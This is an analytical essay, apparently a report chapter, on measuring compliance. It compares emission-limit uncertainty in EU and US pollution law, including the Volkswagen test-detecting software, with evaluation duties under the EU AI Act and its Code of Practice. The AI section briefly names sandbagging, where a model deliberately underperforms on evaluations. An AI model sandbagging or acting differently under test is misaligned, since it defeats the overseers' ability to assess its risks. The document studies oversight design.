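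A laboratory can estimate its uncertainty by listing the known influences on the measurement and combining their effects. This leaves out anything not on the list, which Speziale pointed out typically includes sampling, data handling and human error. In comparison exercises, several teams measure the same gas and the organiser looks at how far their results differ. The differences also reflect these omitted errors, but they cannot show how much each source of error contributed.

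The French industrial safety institute INERIS runs such comparisons on a test rig. A boiler burning gas, light fuel oil or biomass supplies real flue gas, to which staff can add heat, moisture and measured doses of pollutants. The gas circulates through a heated steel loop with 12 sampling ports, which all receive gas of the same composition. About 20 sets of reference equipment measured carbon monoxide (CO) in parallel in each of several weeks between 2013 and 2015.

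The standard for the CO reference method requires an uncertainty below 6% at 50 mg/Nm³, the daily limit for waste incinerators. Speziale reported that the comparisons gave uncertainties of 10–22% at that concentration and about 75% at 10 mg/Nm³. INERIS's results roughly follow the curve U = 433 × C^(−0.774), where C is the concentration in mg/Nm³ and U is the uncertainty in per cent. The curve gives an uncertainty of 21% (about 10 mg/Nm³) at 50 mg/Nm³ and 73% (about 7 mg/Nm³) at 10 mg/Nm³, so the absolute uncertainty falls by less than a third when the concentration falls by four fifths.

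The results for HCl were worse. The standard allows an uncertainty of 30%, but the laboratories' results had an uncertainty of 45% at 20 mg/Nm³, and of 50–180% at 5–20 mg/Nm³ when the gas also contained ammonia. HCl and ammonia combine into ammonium chloride, which disturbs the measurement of both. Operators inject ammonia to reduce NOx, so reducing NOx this way can make HCl harder to measure.

Incineration trade bodies commissioned the INERIS study and had an interest in showing that low limits are hard to verify. The measurements are also more than ten years old. But INERIS is accredited to organise such comparisons, and it is unsurprising that results from independent teams vary more than predicted by a calculation that ignores differences between teams.

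Speziale drew a further conclusion about calibration. A reference method should be much more accurate than the monitor it calibrates, and the standards do not guarantee this even on paper:

| Pollutant | Directive's maximum uncertainty | Monitor's share of it | Maximum for the reference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO | 10% | 7.5% | 6% |
| NOx | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 20% | 15% | 20% |
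| Dust | 30% | 22.5% | 20% |
| HCl | 40% | 30% | 30% |

For sulphur dioxide, the reference method may be less accurate than the instrument it is used to calibrate. Using the same method everywhere still makes plants comparable if different teams' errors are similar, but the INERIS results cast some doubt on whether they are.

### From a reading to a finding of breach

Under Annex V of the Directive, which sets minimum requirements for large combustion plants, the 95% confidence interval of a single measurement may not exceed 10% of the emission limit for CO, 20% for NOx and sulphur dioxide, and 30% for dust. To allow for measurement uncertainty, operators subtract this interval from their measured averages, and only the resulting "validated" averages are compared with the limit.

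Suppose a boiler has a NOx limit of 150 mg/Nm³ and a reading of 170. Subtracting 20% of the limit, or 30, gives 140, so the boiler complies. If the correction were 10% of the limit, or 15, the same reading would give 155 and the boiler would be in breach.

A correction of 30 raises the limit for readings to 180, and a correction of 15 raises it to 165. The correction is meant to protect operators from penalties for measurement errors. If errors are normally distributed and the true 95% interval is ±15, a boiler that emits exactly 150 will give a reading above 165 only 2.5% of the time, but with a correction of 15, a boiler that emits 165 will pass half the time. EU law gives operators the benefit of the doubt by subtracting the uncertainty from the reading. A stricter regulator could add it instead and require operators to prove that they comply. Anyone who sets a numerical limit for AI models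 will also have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

Annex V also allows for fluctuations. Under *Assessment of compliance with emission limit values* (2020), the UK's copy of the relevant part, a continuously monitored plant complies with the Annex's own limits if no validated monthly average exceeds the limit, no validated daily average exceeds 110% of it, and 95% of the year's validated hourly averages stay within 200% of it. Some hourly averages could therefore be more than twice the limit without a breach, provided the daily and monthly conditions were also met.

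The fixed deduction is flawed because a plant with an excellent monitor may subtract as much as one with a mediocre monitor. But Speziale and Robinson noted that if each plant subtracted its own uncertainty, a laboratory with an uncertainty of 50% of the limit would make compliance easier than a more precise one would, so operators might prefer poor laboratories. Capping the uncertainty, for example at 10% of the limit, removes most of this advantage.

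For plants whose limits come from BAT conclusions, practice varied between member states, and the European Union gave this as its reason for adding Article 15a in 2024. Under the article, the correction may not exceed the uncertainty of the measuring method, so a plant whose method is accurate to within 15 mg/Nm³ can no longer subtract 30. The article also required the Commission to adopt a common method for assessing compliance by 1 September 2026. That method must cover how to determine validated averages and how to account for uncertainty and for how often a plant exceeds its limit. It will take precedence over the compliance rules in Annex V.

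In its 2024 letter, the European Commission planned to base the correction on the actual uncertainty of the measured value at 95% confidence. The maximum permissible uncertainty would only determine whether a measurement is valid. For the boiler with a limit of 150 and an actual uncertainty of 15, the method would have to specify the outcome for three readings: 145, which is below the limit without the correction; 160, which is below it only after the correction; and 170, which is above it even after the correction. The method would also have to cover the case where the actual uncertainty is 35, above the permissible 30.

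No European standard yet explains how to calculate the full uncertainty of a continuous monitor. As an interim method, the Commission proposed deriving it from the scatter of the differences between paired readings in the QAL2 test. If the standard deviation of those differences (s_D) is 6 mg/Nm³, the 95% interval would be about ±12 mg/Nm³.

Speziale and Robinson had already rejected this approach as technically unsound. If the testing team's equipment reads 10% too high, the calibration line passes that error on to the monitor. The two sets of readings then agree closely and the scatter is small, even though both are wrong. The Commission conceded that the scatter isn't the monitor's true uncertainty, but defended using it as the most pragmatic option until a better standard exists. That seems reasonable as a temporary rule. Its main weakness is that the correction may be too small to protect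 an operator whose testing team made a systematic error.

It is unclear whether the Commission met its 1 September deadline for the compliance method, and no adopted text had been found by early October 2026. A committee of member states must vote on the draft before the Commission adopts it. The European Commission's *BREF News* (2026) reported that on 13 July the committee approved two other draft acts, one on pig and poultry farms and one revising the guidance for BAT reference documents, but did not mention the compliance method. The revised guidance had been due on 1 July, so the Commission was already late with that act. Article 15a's cap on the correction is in the Directive itself and doesn't depend on the compliance method.

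### Limits close to what instruments can resolve

As limits fall, the uncertainty in milligrams stays almost the same, so it becomes a larger share of the limit. Suppose the uncertainty is 7 mg/Nm³, roughly what the INERIS curve gives for CO at a concentration of 10 mg/Nm³. If operators may subtract all of it from their readings, a nominal limit of 10 becomes an effective limit of 17, and halving the nominal limit to 5 lowers the effective limit only to 12. If the law instead caps the correction at 10% of the limit, a plant that emits 4 mg/Nm³ may get a reading of 8 and appear to break a limit of 5.

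Calibration also suffers when concentrations are low and steady. For NOx at one plant with a limit of 200 mg/Nm³, Speziale showed a nearly perfect calibration line, because the concentrations were high and the operator could vary them. For dust at another plant, the concentrations were so low and steady that the line sloped downwards, so a higher signal from the monitor gave a lower dust value. The monitor still passed the variability test, because the permitted scatter depends on the limit. With a dust limit of 10 mg/Nm³, it would be about 1.5 mg/Nm³, several times the actual readings.

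Poor calibration at very low concentrations does no harm as long as the limit is far above them. A monitor that can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.3 mg/Nm³ of dust can still show that a plant is well below a limit of 10 mg/Nm³. Speziale accepted this for existing limits but was concerned that new limits based on BAT-AELs would remove the margin, so that clean plants would appear to be in breach. She also objected that the incineration working group had collected emission data without the calibration results, which would have shown how far to trust the lowest values. As a result, a BAT-AEL range could partly reflect differences between instruments.

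This problem is more serious for some pollutants than others. The coal boiler's NOx range of 65–150 mg/Nm³ is probably high enough for good calibration. Its ammonia range of <3–10 mg/Nm³ is closer to the concentrations at which the laboratories struggled to measure HCl, although INERIS's HCl figures don't show how accurately the laboratories would have measured ammonia.

Speziale and Robinson proposed that authorities set no limit that available methods cannot verify, "until technological progress allows for better performances". This rule makes sense for enforcement, since an authority can't prove a breach that no instrument can detect. But it may slow progress, because manufacturers have less reason to develop better monitors if no limit requires them. Longer sampling or averaging can sometimes help by reducing random error, but it does not correct a faulty calibration. The European Commission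 wanted to leave the problem of low concentrations mainly to CEN's technical groups. If the uncertainty exceeded the permissible maximum at a low concentration, this would be noted in the compliance report, and the authority could decide whether to take it into account. In borderline cases, that discretion would bring back some of the national differences that Article 15a was meant to remove.

### Who measures and who checks

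Operators do most of the measuring. They own the continuous monitors, carry out the drift checks and usually hire the laboratories for calibration and periodic measurements. The permit specifies the method, the frequency and how to evaluate the results, which operators must report to the authority at least once a year. This arrangement saves public money and produces far more data than inspectors could collect, but it puts operators in charge of the instruments even though they have the most to lose from a high reading.

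Readings from a faulty monitor don't count, so an operator might be tempted to declare a fault whenever emissions rise. Fixed rules on missing data limit this abuse, though an operator could still hide a few hours of high emissions. Under Annex V, a day with more than three invalid hourly averages is invalid. If more than ten days in a year are invalid for this reason, the authority must require the operator to make the monitor more reliable.

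Authorities check operators mainly through the outside laboratories' parallel measurements, the monitoring reports and site visits. They must visit the riskiest plants at least once a year and the least risky at least every three years, and they may take their own samples. An operator could still cheat by limiting emissions only while outsiders are measuring, much as some carmakers programmed vehicles to detect emissions tests. Continuous monitoring between visits makes this harder, because the operator would also have to falsify the records for the rest of the year.

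The 2024 revision strengthened the sanctions. Authorities should be able to suspend a plant if it keeps breaking its permit and fails to act on an inspection report, thereby endangering health or risking significant harm to the environment. For the most serious infringements by companies, the European Union requires member states to set the maximum fine at at least 3% of the company's annual EU turnover. An authority needs a measurement that a court will accept to impose such a fine for breaching an emission limit, and a prescribed method gives the operator fewer grounds to dispute the figure.

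## When rules about results work and how they fail

EU emission limits are an easy case for performance rules, because pollution leaves a plant at a known point and regulators have spent decades learning to measure it there. Most harms are harder to measure. Scholars of regulation, many of them American, have tried to state when a regulator should prescribe a result, a technique or a way of managing risk. Their theory is fairly simple, but it rests mostly on reasoning and case histories.

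### The conditions for each kind of rule

Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that a firm usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it causes, but has little reason to pay for the reduction or share what it knows. If finding and enforcing good rules cost the government nothing, any kind of rule would work, since officials could write a perfectly detailed technique rule for every factory. Because it does cost something, the best kind of rule depends mainly on how expensive it is to measure the result and how similar the firms are. Similarity includes stability over time, so an industry of identical factories still counts as varied if its technology changes every few years.

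| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Result is cheap to measure | Performance rule or technique rule | Performance rule |
| Result is very costly or impossible to measure | Technique rule | Management rule |

An invented example shows why differences between firms matter. Two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and the regulator wants each to halve its emissions. The best-known cleaning device would cost the first factory €1 million and the second €5 million, because the second has no room for it. But the second could get the same result by changing its fuel for €2 million. A rule that prescribes the device costs the two firms €6 million, and a limit of 50 tonnes each costs them €3 million. (A uniform limit isn't always the cheapest option either. If the first factory could eliminate all its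 emissions for €2.5 million, a system of tradable permits would let the second pay it to do so.)

Coglianese and Lazer accept that a regulator can measure a substitute that correlates well with the result instead of the result itself. For example, officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Substitutes make performance rules possible in many more cases, but the rules then depend on the correlation.

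In the table, management rules are for the most difficult case, where officials can neither measure the result nor name a technique that suits everyone. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of a management rule here "just potential", because they depend on the firm taking the public's goals seriously when it plans and then carrying out the plan. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. The firms don't have to follow the plan, and the public can't read it.

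The US system of hazard plans for meat processors is stricter, but May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, described a serious lapse there too. Inspectors failed to act against a ground-beef plant with repeated problems from January 2001 until summer 2002, when its owner, ConAgra, recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

It is unclear how well these conditions predict which rules succeed. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarised a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies. Several participants thought that performance rules were probably better than technique rules in the vast majority of situations. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead looked for a systematic study comparing the two and could not find one. Fourteen years later, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese,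 2017) still described the reasons for preferring performance rules as largely theoretical.

### What it takes to check a result

A performance rule can be loose or tight. Coglianese and Nash illustrate this with plants beside a railway. A loose rule requires that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight one requires them to stay at least three feet from the track. Anyone with a tape measure can check the tight rule, but a railway could comply with it and still leave a strip of dry brush four feet away. The loose rule covers the brush, though the railway and the inspector may disagree about what counts as a hazard.

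A regulator can't set a sensible limit without knowing how the measured quantity relates to the harm. In US meat inspection, according to May, the limits for Salmonella were enforceable because rigorous studies supported values for different types of food. Comparable data did not exist for E. coli in 2004, so although plants had to test for it, the criteria for judging the results were not enforceable.

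Rules about results also require someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, which regulators may be reluctant to do openly. May cited a survey of officials involved in writing US building codes, in which only 20% were comfortable naming an acceptable number of deaths for a risk analysis. A technique rule lets them avoid naming one, because they can simply require two exits and a sprinkler.

Rare disasters cause a different problem, because even a perfect count of them provides little information. Suppose a rule allows one severe accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a country runs 100 reactors for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years in total. If the reactors are exactly as safe as the rule requires, the chance of a decade without an accident is about 90%. If they are ten times more dangerous, the chance is still about 37%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the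 reactors comply, and regulators would have to wait for accidents to get better evidence.

Regulators in such fields usually rely on simulations instead. Simulations require assumptions, such as how people react to a fire alarm, and cannot cover every way an accident might unfold. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm honestly believes a model that happens to favour its own design. Regulators can reduce this risk by prescribing how firms build their models, but doing so removes some of the flexibility that made a performance rule attractive. A firm that is nominally free to choose its reactor design may in practice be limited to designs that the approved model can handle.

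Regulators can also watch for warning signs between accidents. A nuclear plant that shuts down unexpectedly several times a year may have problems, although the shutdowns themselves are harmless. Such signs let officials step in early, but they measure the result even less directly than a simulation does.

The workshop also discussed the consequences of being wrong. Design standards, a form of technique rule, might be preferable when the danger is high and existing technologies are known to work well. High danger alone isn't enough, because the regulator also has to know what to prescribe.

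### The fallback in the US Clean Air Act

American air pollution law turns part of this theory into a legal test. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act (*Standards of performance for new stationary sources* in the U.S. Code), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) derives numerical limits for new plants from the best system of emission reduction proven in practice, taking cost into account. This resembles the way the EU derives its emission levels from the best available techniques. Section 111 allows the EPA to require a particular cleaning technology only under section 111(h).

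Section 111(h) allows the EPA to prescribe a design, equipment, a work practice or a way of operating if it is "not feasible to prescribe or enforce" a numerical standard. This covers two cases. The first is when the pollutant cannot be emitted through a pipe or chimney built to capture it, as with dust blowing off an open heap, or when a law forbids using one. The second is when measurement is impractical for a whole class of sources, for technological or economic reasons; difficulty at a single firm is not enough.

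Three conditions keep the exception narrow. When the EPA prescribes equipment, it must make sure that firms operate and maintain it properly. It must accept another method if someone shows that the method reduces emissions at least as much. And it must go back to a numerical standard as soon as one becomes feasible. Section 112(h) contains a very similar exception for hazardous air pollutants such as asbestos.

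The Act therefore makes numerical limits the default and prescribed techniques the substitute. The choice between them depends on whether results can be measured. Similarity among firms plays no part, though Coglianese and Lazer consider it just as important for a technique rule. The EPA can partly make up for this omission by setting different standards for different types and sizes of plant.

Congress added these fallbacks in the late 1970s, when the courts were dealing with a dispute over asbestos. The EPA had required demolition contractors to wet and remove certain asbestos materials before tearing a building down. A procedure seemed more practical than a numerical limit because a building under demolition has no chimney and fibres can escape from any part of it. Federal prosecutors charged a contractor, Adamo Wrecking, with breaking the rule. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States*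 (1978), the Supreme Court held that the procedure was not an "emission standard" under the 1970 Act because it prescribed a way of working and not a level of emissions, so the company could not be prosecuted for violating an emission standard.

The Court based its decision on the powers Congress had given the EPA, not on whether wetting asbestos was a good idea. It held that a power to limit emissions did not include a power to prescribe working methods. Section 111(h) now settles the point for new plants by treating a prescribed technique as a standard of performance for most purposes of the Act. Lawmakers who expect a regulator will sometimes need to prescribe methods would do well to give it that power expressly.

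### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety. An official review had found the old system inefficient and too restrictive for builders who wanted to use cheaper alternatives. The new Act allowed either the local authority or a private certifier to certify a building, and it did not specify any inspections during construction.

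In the mid-1990s, water damage began to appear in apartment blocks and expensive houses, especially those with a type of panel cladding or synthetic stucco. May cited reports of up to 18,000 affected homes. Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) put the figure at up to nearly 90,000 buildings. The estimates presumably grew because damp inside a wall can go unnoticed for years. Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry* gives a consensus forecast of NZ$11.3 billion for repairs, in 2008 prices.

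May drew on two inquiries to explain what went wrong. One, the Hunn report, found that the rules set no performance objective for providing shelter and gave little detail on keeping moisture out. There were also no approved methods for dealing with weathertightness. An inspector who doubted a new cladding in 1996 had no figure to compare it with and no agreed test to order. Local authorities and private certifiers could not judge unfamiliar products, and many certifiers had little training.

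The system also rewarded lenient checking. Developers could choose where to build and who would certify the result, and some local authorities were lenient to attract construction. May described the outcome as a race to the bottom in approval standards. Better training for certifiers would have helped, but a certifier who refused to approve a doubtful wall would still have risked losing the job to someone less careful.

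The unmet condition was that the result be measurable at the time of approval. A homeowner can tell when a wall leaks, but the certifier had to predict whether it would leak over the following decades. A tighter rule could have required a sample wall to withstand a specified water spray for several hours, but the test would still only have predicted how the wall would cope with years of rain, movement and poor maintenance. Since builders were also experimenting with new materials, weathertightness arguably belonged in the table's most difficult cell, where neither a performance rule nor a technique rule works well.

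Not everyone accepts the crisis as evidence against performance rules. Both inquiries supported the approach but criticised how New Zealand had applied it. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, questioned earlier reviews that had blamed the performance-based law. Regulatory Toolkit adds that the repair bill does not measure the reform's costs and benefits. A full account would also include any money builders and buyers saved because of the freer rules.

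May pointed out that similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver's regulators suspended use of the cladding until the code was updated, while in New Zealand the problem grew into a national crisis. May concluded that the details of the New Zealand system were to blame, not performance rules as such. That seems right about why the walls leaked, but vagueness was one of those details, and it probably helps explain why officials took so long to act.

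Going back to the old rules would also have had a drawback. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of New Zealand's building controls, argues that traditional institutions are inherently conservative and would probably hold back innovation. It calls for new institutions that can pool knowledge and decide whether to allow a technology when nobody can accurately measure how it will perform in every circumstance.

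### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen evaded a precise emissions rule. US law set a numerical limit for the NOx in a car's exhaust and prescribed a laboratory test to measure it. But some of Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet the limit without losing performance, according to the Resources article *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The company programmed its cars to recognise the test and fully activate the emission controls only while it was running, so the cars polluted more on the road.

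The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn reported on its website that the EPA, in a notice of violation issued on 18 September 2015, put the cars' NOx emissions in real driving at 10 to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries had sold 11 million vehicles with the software since 2009, nearly half a million of them in the United States. The deception went undetected for almost seven years and came to light because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

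Equipment that gets around an emissions test, legally called a "defeat device", was already illegal when Volkswagen installed it, and the EPA had seen a similar case before. In 1998 it sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines, which had programmed their engines to meet the limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test. On long drives, the engines switched to a setting that saved fuel but produced more NOx. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of NOx, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million but disputed that they had installed defeat devices.

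The two road tests showed that NOx could be measured without great expense. The laboratory test used about half an hour of driving to represent thousands of hours, which may be reasonable for an honestly designed car. But once the car could detect the test, the laboratory figure was no longer a reliable guide to emissions in traffic, and repeating the test more carefully would only have produced more precise figures for a situation that never occurred on the road.

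A firm can also exploit a fixed test without secret software. Coglianese called this "teaching to the test" in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) and distinguished it from fraud. If a test covers a dozen combinations of speed and load, engineers can make the engine clean at those twelve points and economical everywhere else. Heavy fines may deter a company from lying to the regulator, but only a broader or less predictable test stops it from designing engines for the test conditions alone.

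The test may also leave out something important, so a firm can comply in good faith and still cause harm. Early US airbags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, and they killed many children and smaller adults. Medicine bottles that met the first standard for child resistance were so hard to open that some adults left the caps off. Regulators later added dummies of several sizes to the airbag tests and required bottles that adults could open.

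Regulators responded to the diesel cases by extending their tests to real driving. After the truck settlement, the EPA added limits covering a wide range of speeds and loads, and later introduced tests that use portable instruments on trucks in service. The EU began requiring road tests for new car models in September 2017.

Road tests are harder for a car's software to recognise than laboratory tests, but their results are less repeatable because they depend on traffic, weather and the driver. In the early years, the EU allowed diesel cars to emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Part of the extra allowance gave manufacturers time to adapt, and part covered the uncertainty of portable instruments. The regulator gave up some precision to get a figure that reflects ordinary use. Continuous monitoring at a power station largely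 avoids this trade-off because it records normal operation all year.

### Technique rules have their own failures

Defenders of performance rules can reply that the alternatives are no safer. A technique rule can freeze an industry's technology. Coglianese and Lazer add that firms may rely on required cleaning equipment and overlook production changes that would create less pollution. A technique rule also rewards firms for meeting its terms even if they don't achieve its purpose. Volkswagen's cars had emission controls, so they would have met a rule that only required the equipment, without any cheating.

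The evidence is also biased, because failures under performance rules are easier to see. This may partly explain why those rules have produced the more memorable scandals. A performance rule contains a number, so a journalist or researcher can show that a firm missed it by a factor of 40. Under a technique rule, a filter may work badly for twenty years without breaking any limit. Several participants in the 2002 workshop said that prescriptive rules can be a "fig leaf", because people may not know how much protection they provide.

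Performance rules don't guarantee innovation either. A firm that tries an unproven technique may miss the limit, so the safe choice is to buy what others already use. Section 111 addresses this with temporary waivers for promising new systems. A waiver ends seven years after the EPA grants it or four years after the plant starts operating, whichever comes first.

These objections are good reasons to avoid technique rules where a trustworthy measurement exists. They are weaker where none exists, because regulators couldn't tell what firms did with the freedom a performance rule gave them. A tested technique at least offers some protection, provided the rule also covers its operation and upkeep. Regulators can also combine the two approaches. US passenger trains must have structures that absorb energy in a crash, and a further rule sets how much of the impact they must absorb in crash tests.

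The usual way to keep a prescribed technique from blocking new ones is to let firms use any method that works equally well, as section 111(h) does. But when the EPA has prescribed a technique because nobody can measure emissions in the field, an inventor has to prove equal performance without field measurements. For example, a demolition contractor with a new foam for binding asbestos might tear down identical walls in a sealed hall, some treated with water and some with foam, and count the fibres in the air. If the foam did as well as water, the EPA could approve it for open building sites, but only by assuming that it works as well there as in the hall.

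## What AI laws and codes now require of model evaluations

The evaluation clauses in AI laws combine rules on technique, performance and management, sometimes within one sentence, and many of these clauses regulate the test rather than the model. AI laws do not rank these kinds of rules by preference, unlike the US Clean Air Act, which puts numerical limits before prescribed techniques.

### The duty to evaluate in the EU's AI Act

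Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

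This clause is mainly a technique rule for the test. "Standardised protocols and tools" governs how a provider measures, much as EN standards govern how a laboratory analyses flue gas, and adversarial testing is a named method. The duty to document is a small management rule. The clause states a purpose for the testing but does not require any particular result. A provider whose model breaks into 45 of 50 practice networks complies as fully as one whose model breaks into none, provided that both tested properly.

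Article 55 calls for protocols that are both "standardised" and "state of the art", but these requirements can conflict. Standards bodies often need years to agree on a protocol, while AI evaluators constantly revise their methods. A provider that follows a three-year-old protocol may meet the first requirement but not the second, and Article 55 doesn't specify which should prevail.

The article's next point requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. This is closer to a performance rule, since mitigation is supposed to change the outcome. But it is a very loose one, because the article doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

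Article 55(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, gives providers three ways to show compliance. They can follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and are then presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until such a standard exists, they can rely on a code of practice. Or they can demonstrate "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. This last option resembles the freedom of plant operators to use techniques that the BAT conclusions don't list, except that AI providers have no emission level to point to and must persuade the Commission by argument.

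According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The figure is under review. It determines which models the duties apply to, as the 50-megawatt threshold does for large combustion plants, and exceeding 10²⁵ operations isn't a breach.

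### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Commission can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the provider's tests. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 92*, its AI Office may do so to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information already collected is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.

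The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may request the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can order the provider to switch off logging, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what the testers asked.

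The regulation is similarly detailed on the experts' independence. For example, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rules on evaluations prescribe neither a method nor a score for the test itself. An environmental inspector can compare a gas sample with the limit in the plant's permit, but a Commission expert who finds that a model breaks into 45 networks has no legal figure to compare that with. The finding could still help prove that the provider breached its duty to assess and mitigate risks, by showing that its own assessment missed a serious ability.

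In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must have made a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

### How the Code of Practice regulates testing

Most of the detail on evaluation is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose drafting Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. But signatories commit to its measures, which makes it the nearest equivalent so far to the BAT conclusions.

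Before placing a model on the market, signatories to the Code must carry out evaluations that are at least "state of the art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. It lists question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people only as examples. The only method it requires in every evaluation programme is open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed list of tasks.

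The Code also requires evaluations to be rigorous, which it defines as having internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the hacking test, internal validity means the score is accurate for the practice networks, so the evaluators must prevent errors such as the model having seen the solutions in its training data. External validity means the score is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour on real networks. Reproducibility means another team using the same data, code and conditions would get a consistent result. These are performance requirements, but they apply to the quality of the test rather than its results.

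None of these requirements includes a number. The Code mentions "large enough sample sizes" as a way to show internal validity, but a signatory must decide for itself how large is enough. If a model can break into 5% of networks of a certain kind, a test on ten such networks has about a 40% chance of showing at least one success, and a test on 50 has about a 92% chance. By contrast, the European standard for calibrating chimney monitors requires at least 15 valid pairs of readings.

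Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. They must also match the conditions of expected use, such as the tools the model will have.

The duty to match misusers is probably the closest the Code comes to a good performance rule for evaluations, because it sets a goal and lets companies choose how to meet it. If a criminal group could make 1,000 attempts at a task, a test with five attempts would be hard to defend. But signatories write the risk scenarios in which these misusers appear, so a company can test less if it imagines a lone amateur rather than a well-funded gang.

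The Code requires signatories to protect their unreleased models from theft by, among others, outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It gives no similarly specific profile of the misusers whom evaluators have to match. The security rules also resemble the BAT conclusions in structure. They list measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, and a signatory may replace many of them with others that achieve the same objective.

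### Staff, time, access and outside evaluators

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code gives three indicative qualifications: a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. A biologist who has never tested an AI model might therefore form an adequate team with a programmer who knows no biology.

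The best-known number in the Code is "at least 20 business days", the period it describes as appropriate for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. The figure is an example of sufficient time, so a shorter evaluation isn't automatically a breach, though the signatory would presumably have to justify it. It also sets only a duration, so a team could meet it with a poor test.

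Teams must have adequate computing power and access to the model. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses every question about weapons may score zero on a test of weapons knowledge. Testing the version without refusals shows what users could obtain if they got around them. "Adequate" and "appropriate" leave room for disputes over access, which matters because outside evaluators often have limited access and time.

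In addition to their own tests, signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model. One exception applies if a signatory searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluators. It may then proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a signatory that offers them unattractive terms could end up with no external test and only a wider safety margin, whose size it sets itself.

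The AI Office can check some of this work through the Model Report, which signatories normally submit by the time they place a model on the market. The report must describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities, and it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Signatories must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. These requirements are management rules, even though they include numbers. Five samples may show that a model failed because its tools crashed, but they can't establish how often that happened.

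### Developers set their own limits on risk

Signatories use the evaluation results to help decide whether to release the model. They must divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They then explain how they use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for uncertainties such as under-elicitation. If the risk isn't acceptable, they may not proceed until they have made it acceptable.

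This could produce firm limits. For example, a company might commit to adding stronger safeguards before releasing any model that breaks into at least 20 of the 50 practice networks. But another company could choose 40, or a different test, and the Code sets no common figure for judging either choice. As with the US hazard plans for meat, this management rule requires firms to write their own performance rules.

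Signatories may express their final estimate of risk as a probability distribution, but they may also use words, such as a grade of "moderate" or an "unlikely" probability combined with a "high" impact. Two companies could use "unlikely" for quite different probabilities, so the AI Office would have to compare their reasoning as well as their conclusions.

One provision does compare a model's scores with a fixed reference. A signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks are short, inexpensive tests. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

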